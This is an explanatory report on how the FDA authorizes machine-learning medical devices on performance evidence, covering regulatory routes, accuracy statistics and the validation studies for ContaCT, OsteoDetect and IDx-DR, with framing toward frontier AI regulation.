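# How the FDA authorizes machine-learning medical devices on performance evidence, and what this implies for frontier AI models

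## What the FDA authorizes and the legal standard it applies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the country. Since 1995 it has authorized more than 1,600 that use artificial intelligence, most of them in radiology. Most of the models in these devices come from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on thousands of examples. Developers do not write the resulting rules by hand, and often no one can state them afterwards. The FDA, which has a reputation for strictness, does not require manufacturers to explain how a trained model gets from a scan to an answer. It looks at how the device performs or how closely it resembles one already on the market.

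Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are at least as opaque as the programs that read X-rays. Some policy proposals would have a regulator approve them much as the FDA approves medical products. How much of the FDA's example applies to frontier models depends on the details of what the FDA requires.

### The devices on the FDA's list

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) gives the latest full count, based on a copy of the FDA's public list made on October 15, 2026. The list had 1,614 entries, with decision dates from September 1995 to June 29, 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76.2%), cardiology for 154 and neurology for 73. Most of the growth is recent, with annual authorizations rising from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. *Three Decades of Food and Drug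 Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) reports 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025 and almost the same share for radiology.

The total counts authorizations, and a new version of a program often gets its own entry, so there are fewer distinct devices than entries. When Alshahrani merged entries with the same maker and product name, about 1,195 distinct devices remained (one company, Aidoc, had 35 entries for six product names). Roughly a quarter of the entries, 399, are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment, in which the AI typically cleans up the image or takes a measurement without making a diagnosis.

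The list also omits some devices. The FDA calls it "not a comprehensive resource" on the web page that carries it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summary of each authorization or in the device's classification, so they can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The number of authorized devices that use some machine learning is therefore unknown, and probably higher than the list's count.

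### When software is a medical device

US law defines a device, roughly, as a product that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly by chemical action in the body. The maker's intention matters more than the technology. Software can be a device even though it has no physical form. Image-processing code is a device if it is sold for measuring tumors on scans, but not if it is sold for sorting holiday photographs.

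Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration, electronic patient records, and wellness apps unrelated to any disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives a doctor or nurse recommendations about a patient. To qualify for that exclusion, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

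This exclusion is the only part of the basic legal scheme in which being able to follow a program's reasoning has a direct legal effect. A program may avoid regulation as a device if a clinician can check its advice. If the clinician has to take the advice on trust, the program remains a device and must go through the FDA, which can authorize it even if its reasoning stays hidden. Software that analyzes medical images cannot use the exclusion, however transparent it is, so most of the products on the list were never eligible for it.

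### Risk classes and routes to market

The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need.

Class I devices need only general controls, the duties that apply to every device, such as registering the factory, reporting injuries and running a quality system. Most class I devices reach the market without prior review. Class II devices need general controls plus special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. A device belongs in class III if it supports life, matters greatly to health or carries a potentially unreasonable risk, and the FDA lacks the information to conclude that general and special controls would be enough. Most AI-enabled devices fall in class II.

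Special controls can include performance standards, particular tests, patient registries and monitoring after sale. They apply, for example, to software that analyzes pictures from a capsule endoscope, a camera the patient swallows. The FDA first placed this type of software in class II in December 2023 and published the formal order on November 30, 2026. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks that the controls address.

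Any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 is in class III by default. There are three routes to market. A manufacturer can accept that class and seek premarket approval, show that its device is equivalent to one in a lower class, or ask the FDA to create a new classification. The counts below are Alshahrani's, and the review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of 952 listed devices authorized up to 2024.

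| Route | Which devices | What the applicant must show | Entries on the list | Median review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo grant | New type, low or moderate risk | General or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
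| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

**510(k) clearance** is named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a legally marketed device that it chooses for comparison. Under the statute, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the applicant must also show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and does not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". A technological difference counts only if it is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or another feature.

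A company that has built a program to flag suspected strokes on CT scans might choose an older stroke-flagging program as its predicate. The two have the same intended use, but the new program uses a different kind of neural network, trained on different scans, and the FDA may treat that as a significant change of design. If so, the company has to supply data, including clinical data if the FDA considers it necessary, to show that its program is as safe and effective as the old one. In practice, much of this data is the program's accuracy on a set of test scans. Neither company has to explain what its network is doing, so the FDA can find two models substantially equivalent even if nobody understands how either one works.

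The outcome of the comparison also determines the device's class. Under the FDA's guidance on these comparisons, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that passes enters the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements, while one that fails goes into class III. A device that passes can then serve as a predicate for later devices, and auditors of the public record have documented weaknesses in the resulting chains.

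**A De Novo grant** is for a device with no suitable predicate. The manufacturer asks the FDA to put the new type of device in class I or II. If it proposes class II, it also drafts special controls and explains why they would be enough. The FDA can decline if it knows of a usable predicate or judges the risk too high. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, came to market this way in 2018.

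Once the FDA grants the request, other manufacturers can use the device as a predicate. Few AI-enabled devices have taken this route, but Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the list had led to 181 later clearances under the same product code (the FDA's label for a device type). A 2018 grant for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery accounts for 85 of these clearances, from 27 manufacturer groups. The special controls that the FDA attaches to a first device can therefore shape the evidence for dozens of later ones, including devices from companies founded after the FDA wrote the controls.

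**Premarket approval** requires the applicant to show that its device is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison to another device. The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) describes one or more pivotal clinical studies as the usual main basis for the decision. Only 21 entries on the AI list were authorized this way, including four supplements to earlier approvals.

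On all three routes, the FDA assesses a device for a stated use, and the law has no category for a device that is safe in general. The statute requires the FDA to judge safety and effectiveness for the people the maker intends the device for and under the conditions of use in its labeling. In a 510(k) review, the FDA determines the intended use from the proposed labeling. Evidence that a stroke program works well on adults in emergency departments therefore does not show how well it works on children.

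### What counts as evidence

The phrase "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" recurs throughout the regulatory scheme. The FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (Part 860 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) defines it, with separate tests for safety and effectiveness in section 860.7.

- There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks, for the intended use and with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury.
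- There is reasonable assurance that a device is effective when its use will give "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population".

A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The regulation lists what qualifies: well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from the evidence, fairly and responsibly, that the device is safe and effective. Isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinions do not qualify, although the FDA may use them to identify devices whose safety or effectiveness is in doubt. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations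 unless the FDA accepts other evidence.

Every item on the list is a record of what happened when people tested or used the device. The list does not include an explanation of how the device produces its effect, though the regulation does not forbid one. Evidence of safety can include "nonclinical investigations", and a careful laboratory study of a model's internals might well qualify. But an applicant can succeed without such a study, and it is hard to see how the study could be enough by itself, since the effectiveness test concerns results in patients.

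A second provision makes it harder for the FDA to ask for more evidence. The statute requires the agency to consider the "least burdensome" way for an applicant to show what is required. In a 510(k) review, the agency may request only "necessary" information, which Congress defined as the minimum that would support the decision. A reviewer who wanted information about a model's internal workings would presumably have to argue that the FDA could not decide the case without it.

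Section 860.7 governs how the FDA classifies devices, sets special controls and approves class III devices. An applicant for 510(k) clearance does not have to prove reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness afresh. It shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, and the assurance comes from the controls already in place for that type of device. So at most 61 of the 1,614 entries, the De Novo grants and premarket approvals, come close to being separate findings that a machine-learning model is safe and effective on its own evidence. The other 1,553 are findings of equivalence, many of them accompanied by performance data.

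### How to read accuracy figures

Performance evidence for a program that flags patients who may have a disease is mostly a count of its right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a device looks for a lung disease on chest X-rays. A hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, and specialists then establish who has the disease. Their conclusions are the reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer.

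| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device flags the patient | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Device does not flag the patient | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Prevalence** is the share of patients who have the disease: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

**Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients whom the device flags: 45 of 50, or 90%. The other five are missed cases.

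**Specificity** is the share of healthy patients whom the device correctly leaves alone: 855 of 950, also 90%.

**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who are really sick: 45 of 140, or about 32%.

The last figure surprises many people. A device that is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy is still wrong about two of every three patients it flags, because the healthy so outnumber the sick. The general formula is

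PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If the same device, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a screening program where only 1% of people have the disease, its positive predictive value falls to about 8%. In a specialist clinic where 30% have it, the value rises to about 79%. A hospital therefore learns little from an accuracy figure unless it knows how common the disease is among its own patients.

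Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold the manufacturer chooses. Most models produce a score, and the device flags every patient whose score is above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the imaginary device might catch 48 of the 50 sick patients and wrongly flag 190 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold.

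The **area under the ROC curve** (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two devices with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of cases at the thresholds their makers chose.

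### Performance, construction and mechanism

A regulator could want to know three different things about the imaginary lung device, and people who argue about "understanding" AI often confuse the three.

The first kind of knowledge is how the device performs. The table above is an example, as is a breakdown of the same figures by age, sex or brand of scanner. To get this knowledge, a tester needs patients, a reference standard and access to the device's outputs, but does not need to examine its internal workings.

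The manufacturer also knows how it built the device, including which hospitals supplied the training images, who labeled them, what type of network the engineers chose and how they decided when to stop training. This information can expose problems that a test might miss. If every training image came from adults, a reviewer has reason to worry that the device may work poorly on children, even before anyone tests it on them.

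Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how the trained model turns the pixels of a particular X-ray into a score. The manufacturer's engineers can print out every parameter and still lack this understanding, because they cannot tell from several million numbers what those numbers jointly detect. Knowing exactly how the model was built is not enough either, because the training procedure rewards the model for matching the labels without specifying which image features it should use.

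Suppose that most of the sick patients in the imaginary study were X-rayed on a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of the image. One model has learned to recognize diseased lung tissue, while another has learned to recognize the marker. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no medical bearing on it. Both models could produce exactly the table above. Someone who understood the second model's internal computation would reject it. Someone with no insight into the model would also reject it after testing it at a hospital where the portable machine prints no marker, but they would need luck or foresight to choose that hospital.

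## How a device's accuracy is tested before authorization

The imaginary lung device correctly flagged 45 of 50 sick patients. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the patients were, how the specialists decided they were sick, and whether the engineers had trained the model on the same X-rays. Manufacturers address these questions in a validation study, which tests the finished device under a plan they write in advance. The manufacturer pays for the study and submits the results to the FDA, which judges them. The FDA encourages manufacturers to send in the plan for comment before they start the study.

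The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives detailed advice on such plans. It is not binding and formally covers only software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a clinician to review, but makers of other devices follow much the same steps.

### The steps of a validation study

The company first defines the device's intended use, which covers the patients, the disease, the scanner, who operates the device and what that person does with its output. The rest of the test plan depends on this definition. The test cases should match it, and if a doctor will look at the device's output next to the scan, the study should probably include doctors.

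The next element is the reference standard, which can be a biopsy or laboratory test, a later scan or examination, the output of another device, or the judgment of experts who review each case. When experts decide, the FDA wants to know how many there were, how qualified they were, what information they had and how the company settled their disagreements. These experts should not also serve as test readers in the same study.

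Even the best available answer can be wrong, and its errors distort the device's score. Suppose the specialists in the lung study wrongly call 2% of the healthy patients sick. The study then counts 19 healthy people as sick, along with the 50 who really are. A perfect device would flag only the 50, so its measured sensitivity would be just 72% (50 of 69). Errors can also make a device look more accurate than it is. If the experts look only at the image that the device analyzes, both will miss any disease that the image doesn't show, and the study won't count it as missed.

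The company then needs test cases from patients whose data played no part in development. Setting aside some of the development data is not enough. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230003)* covers a device that looks for a heart-muscle disease in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). It describes a development set of 831,329 recordings from 301,106 patients, with 80% of the set for training and 20% for internal validation. Engineers typically use an internal portion like this to compare versions of a model and choose settings, so a good score on it partly reflects those choices.

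The same problem arises when a company tests many versions of a model on one set of cases, even if it never trains on them. If twenty versions each have a true sensitivity of 80% and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 86% by luck alone on a test set with 175 sick patients. The FDA discourages reusing test cases for a new or retrained algorithm. If a company reuses them anyway, the agency recommends drawing the cases at random from a growing database, capping the number of times each case is used, logging every access, and keeping a "firewall" so that the developers learn only summary results.

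Before running the test, the company also commits to a minimum performance goal, which the device has to beat by enough to rule out luck. Statisticians account for luck with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For 45 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the goal were 80%, the lung device would fail despite its observed sensitivity of 90%, because the lower end of the interval is below the goal. With 450 correct out of 500, the observed sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 87% to 92%, and the device would pass.

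Nobody may adjust the device during the test, including the threshold above which it flags a patient. If a company could move the threshold after seeing the results, it could trade missed cases for false alarms until both figures looked acceptable.

The last step is to break the results down by age, sex, type of scanner, severity of disease and anything else that might affect accuracy. The FDA asks for enough cases from important groups to calculate an estimate and a confidence interval for each. The company needs enough cases to prove that the device meets its goal in every group only if it wants to claim that it does. The intervals can be very wide. If ten of the 50 sick patients in the lung study were over 80 and the device caught nine of them, its sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

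### Testing on stored scans: ContaCT

Viz.ai's ContaCT is the stroke-alert program whose De Novo grant led to 85 later clearances. It analyzes CT angiograms, scans that use injected dye to show the brain's arteries. If it detects a suspected blockage in a large artery, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. The hospital's radiologists still read every scan as usual.

Viz.ai tested the program on scans that hospitals had already taken, with no clinician using the output. Innolitics' *ContaCT* (2018), an online copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes 300 scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists (two, according to the FDA's announcement of the grant) decided which scans showed a blockage, and another settled any disagreement. The program's sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%), and its specificity was 89.6% (83.7%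 to 93.9%).

Both results exceeded the performance goals, but the FDA redacted the goals in the public version. Outsiders can see that the study ruled out a sensitivity below about 81%, but not whether the goal was 80% or 70%.

A triage program is useful only if it saves time, so Viz.ai also compared how soon a specialist would be notified with the program and under normal care. The program's alert came an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.7 minutes for notification under normal care, and it came earlier in 42 of 44 cases. The comparison covers only 44 cases because radiologists had recorded a notification time for just 85 of the 300 scans, and the program had caught a blockage in 44 of those. The FDA acknowledged that this selection might bias the result but reasoned that the bias couldn't explain a gap of 51 minutes. The FDA seems right about the direction of the effect,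 but the study only timed the software on stored scans, and no patient in it was treated any sooner.

The company also left out scans with metal artifacts, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm, an incomplete skull or badly timed dye. The program screens out unsuitable scans, so these exclusions partly match its use in hospitals. Still, the accuracy figures apply only to clean scans, and stroke patients whose scans are not clean get no benefit from the program.

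The FDA accepted fairly light evidence here because the program's errors should do little harm. If it misses a blockage, the radiologist still reads the scan at the usual time, and the patient is no worse off than without the program. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a few minutes. This reasoning assumes that radiologists do not start treating the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no blockage, and a study on stored scans cannot test that assumption.

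Retrospective standalone testing is cheap and fast because a company can collect hundreds of cases of a rare disease from hospital archives without waiting for new patients. The main danger is selection bias. The archives include only patients whom a doctor chose to scan, and the company then chooses among them. The company can reduce the bias from its own choices by taking every eligible case in sequence or a random sample, but this does not reduce the bias from the doctors' choices.

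### Reading with and without the device: OsteoDetect

OsteoDetect, from Imagen Technologies, examines X-rays of adult wrists for breaks near the end of the radius, the larger bone of the forearm, and draws a box around any it finds. A clinician looks at the marked X-ray alongside the original and makes the diagnosis, so the device helps patients only if it changes what clinicians conclude.

The company started with a standalone test on 1,000 X-ray images from a single site, according to Innolitics' *OsteoDetect* (2018), another copy of an FDA decision summary. Three hand surgeons judged each image, and their majority opinion became the reference standard. The device had a sensitivity of 92.1%, a specificity of 90.2% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.965. Engineers had set the threshold to give an estimated 95% sensitivity on data held back from training, so sensitivity on the new images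 was about 3 percentage points lower than expected.

The results by subgroup show a larger drop. About a third of the images came from patients who had already had surgery on the wrist. In front-to-back views, specificity was 93.4% for wrists without surgery and 77.9% for wrists with it. In side views, it was 95.1% and 75.0%. The device therefore raised false alarms on about a quarter of the unbroken post-surgical wrists and roughly one in twenty of the others. The FDA's summary describes performance as high in all subgroups and reports no statistically detectable effect of surgery. That description is hard to agree with, because the confidence intervals for specificity in the two groups do not overlap.

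For the main study, Imagen recruited 24 clinicians, four from each of six groups: radiologists, orthopedic surgeons, emergency physicians, emergency physician assistants, internists and family doctors. Each clinician read the same 200 cases twice, once with the device and once without, at least a month apart so they would forget the images. For every case, they stated whether the wrist was broken and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this design fully crossed because every reader reads every case. It lets them separate the device's effect from differences in reader skill and case difficulty.

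| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| Sensitivity | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Specificity | 88.9% | 91.4% |

The company's goal was for the area under the curve to be higher with the device than without it, rather than to reach any particular accuracy. The area was 0.049 higher with the device (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.080), so the study met the goal. With the device, clinicians caught 119 more fractures in 2,136 readings of broken wrists and raised 68 fewer false alarms in 2,664 readings of unbroken ones.

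The summary's intervals for sensitivity and specificity are less trustworthy. The interval for sensitivity with the device, 78.5% to 81.9%, matches what one gets by treating the 2,136 readings as independent, but they are 24 readings each of the same 89 broken wrists. A different set of 89 wrists could have changed the result by more than the interval allows for. The analysis of the area under the curve avoids this flaw because it accounts for variation among both readers and cases.

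In the two OsteoDetect studies, the device alone detected 92% of fractures, while clinicians using it detected 80%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the standalone test counted images and the reader study counted patients, but clinicians probably overruled many of the device's correct boxes. The standalone test by itself would have greatly overstated what the device adds in practice.

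Reader studies also have biases. Fractures made up 44.5% of the study's cases, and a clinician who notices that nearly half the wrists are broken may start to see fractures more readily than in a normal shift. The FDA calls this context bias. Readers also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. Both arms of the study share these conditions, so the difference in accuracy between them is more trustworthy than either arm's accuracy alone.

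### A trial in primary care: IDx-DR

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. It reports whether it found more than mild disease, and no doctor reviews the images, so nobody would catch a mistake at the time. Its maker, IDx, tested it prospectively, on patients recruited for the study, in the kind of clinic that would use it.

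*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff at the practices took two pictures of each eye. They had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. If the software rejected the images for poor quality, the staff tried again, and after three failed attempts they used eye drops to widen the pupils.

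A professional photographer then used a different camera to take wide three-dimensional photographs of the same patient's retina, and also scanned its thickness. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin, who did not know what the software had reported, graded the photographs by majority vote on an established severity scale. This reference standard was much more demanding than regrading the device's own pictures, because the photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina.

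IDx funded the trial, and the researchers took several precautions against the company's influence. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, serviced it during the trial and denied IDx access to the images and results until the end. Another contractor managed the data. Neither the readers nor the statisticians could see the device's outputs during the trial.

The researchers set two figures for each measure of accuracy, a floor and a target. The trial had to show with 97.5% confidence that the device's accuracy was above the floor. The target was the accuracy the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

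| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Main estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval of main estimate | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The main estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts specificity for a change in recruitment. During the trial, the researchers started to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. The adjustment made little difference.

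The device comfortably exceeded both floors. Its estimated sensitivity also exceeded the 85% target, which the published abstract presents as meeting a "superiority endpoint". But the lower end of the confidence interval is 81.8%, about three points below the target, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

Whether a 75% minimum is acceptable depends on how well the alternative performs. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases as defined by the same scale. The 25 patients IDx-DR missed tended to have milder disease. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

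The trial is a rare measurement of how much a laboratory result can overstate accuracy. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's better reference standard, less experienced photographers and recruitment of ordinary patients. The laboratory experts had graded the same flat pictures that the software analyzed, so they could miss the same retinal swelling as the software.

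Of the 892 patients who completed all procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading center, and the software rejected the images of 33 others. The accuracy figures cover the remaining 819. Ten of the 33 rejected patients had more than mild disease. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 87% to 83%, but this is harsh because the device's labeling tells clinics to retest such patients or send them to a specialist. The researchers also calculated a worst case in which the device was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity was then 80.7%, still above the floor.

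The 73 patients left out differed from the 819 analyzed. Nearly half had cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with a tenth of those analyzed. Black patients made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analyzed one. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although a simple comparison of those two shares would show one. Among the analyzed patients, the trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy, but this is weak evidence for small groups such as Asian patients, of whom there were only 12.

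Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, also describes a smaller study of consistency. Operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 patients and differed once in ten for the other. The study shows that a patient's result hardly depended on who operated the camera. It doesn't prove that the software is accurate, because a device can make the same error every time.

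Developers of retinal devices run prospective trials even though these cost more than tests on stored images. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a competing product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

### What happens to predictive value outside the study

In the IDx-DR trial, 238 patients tested positive and 173 of them had the disease, a positive predictive value of 72.7%. A clinic should not expect the same figure, because it depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About 24% of the analyzed patients had more than mild retinopathy, partly because of the change in recruitment. Among the 500 who joined under the original rules, the share was 19.4%.

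Suppose that a clinic uses the device on a population in which 5% have the disease, and that sensitivity and specificity stay at their observed values. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 are sick and the device flags about 44 of them. It also flags about 99 of the 950 healthy ones. The formula from the previous section gives

PPV = (0.874 × 0.05) / (0.874 × 0.05 + 0.105 × 0.95) = 0.0437 / 0.1435 ≈ 30.5%.

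| Share of patients with the disease | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24.2% (all analyzed patients) | 72.7% | 95.7% |
| 19.4% (original recruitment rules) | 67% | 97% |
| 5% (hypothetical clinic) | 30.5% | 99.3% |

At the hypothetical clinic, more than two-thirds of referrals are unnecessary, but a negative result is more likely to be correct than in the trial. Unnecessary referrals do little harm when they lead to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway, but they would matter a great deal if the next step were surgery.

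ContaCT's test set is an extreme case because about half of the scans showed a blockage. At the device's measured accuracy, about 89% of alerts in such a set are correct. If one in ten scanned patients had a blockage, slightly fewer than half of the alerts would be correct.

### How many patients a study needs

A company planning a study has to decide how many sick patients to include. With too few, even a good device may fail to clear its goal, as the lung device did. For a single proportion such as sensitivity, a standard formula is

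n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the performance goal and p₁ is the accuracy the company expects. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of passing a device whose true accuracy is only at the goal, and is 1.96 for a risk of 2.5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance that the study succeeds if the device is as accurate as expected, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

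If the goal is 80% and the expected sensitivity is 88%, the top of the fraction is (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.325)², or about 1.118. The bottom is 0.08², or 0.0064, so the study needs about 175 sick patients. Even with that many, a device with a true sensitivity of 88% would fail one time in five.

The number of patients needed depends heavily on the distance between the goal and the expected result, because the formula squares that distance. If the company expected 84% instead of 88%, it would need about 750 sick patients. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer low goals, which is why a reviewer might ask where the goal came from. The formula also reproduces the plan for the IDx-DR trial, which called for 149 patients with the disease (at 85% power) and 682 without it (at 90% power). The trial ended with 198 and 621, respectively.

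All 175 patients must have the disease. If 10% of the people who come to a clinic have it, the company must recruit about 1,750 people to find them. At a prevalence of 1%, it would need 17,500. This is why most studies use enrichment, which means deliberately including a higher share of sick people than a clinic would see. IDx did this by recruiting patients with high blood sugar, and Viz.ai by making about half of its test set positive.

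Sensitivity is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so enrichment does not by itself distort either. It can distort them indirectly if the added patients have more advanced disease that is easier to detect, or if human readers change their habits. Predictive values from an enriched study always need correcting with a prevalence estimate from another source.

Companies can also add unusually difficult cases, such as very small polyps, to see how a device performs on them. The FDA calls this a stress test and encourages it where it suits the device. If the device helps most with difficult cases, the test will exaggerate its average benefit. The agency advises against choosing cases according to how the device performs on them, since a company could then pick cases that give any result it wanted.

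### What a result establishes, and where it holds

A successful study shows that one version of the software, at one threshold, meets the accuracy goal when measured against a particular reference standard in patients like those tested. A reader study instead shows that clinicians like those tested do better with the software than without it.

Neither result shows that patients' health improved, because none of the three manufacturers measured whether patients kept their sight, recovered from their strokes or regained the use of their wrists. The FDA relied on existing medical knowledge to connect accuracy to health. For ContaCT, it used published research that each minute saved before treatment of a stroke adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. This reasoning works because doctors already know the value of finding a blocked artery early. A device that detected something of unknown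 importance could pass the same kind of test without helping patients.

The result also depends on the equipment. The FDA authorized IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) for use with one model of camera, and OsteoDetect supports three X-ray systems. When IDx-DR's maker developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina, it ran a new prospective study at eight practices, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A new medical task also calls for new evidence. For FractureDetect, a later product that covers more bones than OsteoDetect, Imagen ran a standalone test on 11,970 X-rays, according to Innolitics' *FractureDetect (FX)* (2020).

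A change of camera or task is easy to notice, but it is harder to tell whether a hospital's patients and working habits resemble those in the study. The confidence interval does not help much, because it mainly reflects chance variation in which patients the study included. OsteoDetect's images came from one site, ContaCT's from two and IDx-DR's patients from ten. If a model relies on something peculiar to the sites that supplied the test cases, adding more patients from those sites will narrow the interval but will not make the result more likely to hold at another hospital.

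## What manufacturers must disclose about a model

The FDA asks manufacturers for much more than accuracy figures because good test results can miss problems. If reviewers know that every training image came from one hospital, for example, they can suspect that the model depends on something peculiar to that hospital. The clinicians who use a device get a shorter account of the model, and the public gets an even shorter one. The FDA doesn't require anyone, including the manufacturer, to know how the trained model turns a particular scan into a particular answer.

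Only some of these disclosures are legal requirements. The FDA recommends the rest in guidance, and a company can depart from guidance if it satisfies the law in another way.

### The binding rules for retinal software

IDx-DR's De Novo grant created a device type called the retinal diagnostic software device. Its special controls are in section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online copy of its food and drug regulations. The manufacturer has to provide:

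- software documentation, including a "full characterization of technical parameters of the software, including algorithm(s)", the effect of the camera's characteristics on performance, a process for managing security flaws, and safeguards for when a component fails
- clinical results, with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, a confidence interval for each, and a measure of how much the output varies with the operator and the camera
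- a training program for the people who take the pictures, and a test of whether the training works
- a protocol that describes how large a change to the device's specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- labeling with instructions, warnings, a summary of the clinical results, and a description of the patients and clinics in the study

Only the phrase about technical parameters concerns the inside of the model, and the regulation doesn't define it. A company could presumably comply by describing the network's design and handing over its numerical weights, without saying what the network had learned to detect. Nearly everything else on the list concerns how the device behaves and how people use it.

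Under the rule, an analysis can't treat several samples from the same patient as independent without a good reason. OsteoDetect is a different type of device, but a similar rule might have prevented the overly narrow confidence intervals in its summary.

Under the labeling requirement, the manufacturer must tell a clinic how the software performed and on what kind of patients, but it does not have to disclose what type of model the software contains or whose eyes the training images show.

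### What the FDA asks for in a submission

The FDA gives a much fuller list in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance published on January 7, 2025. The FDA had planned to publish it in fiscal year 2024 but missed that deadline and moved it to the next year's list, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance is still a draft. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency has made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

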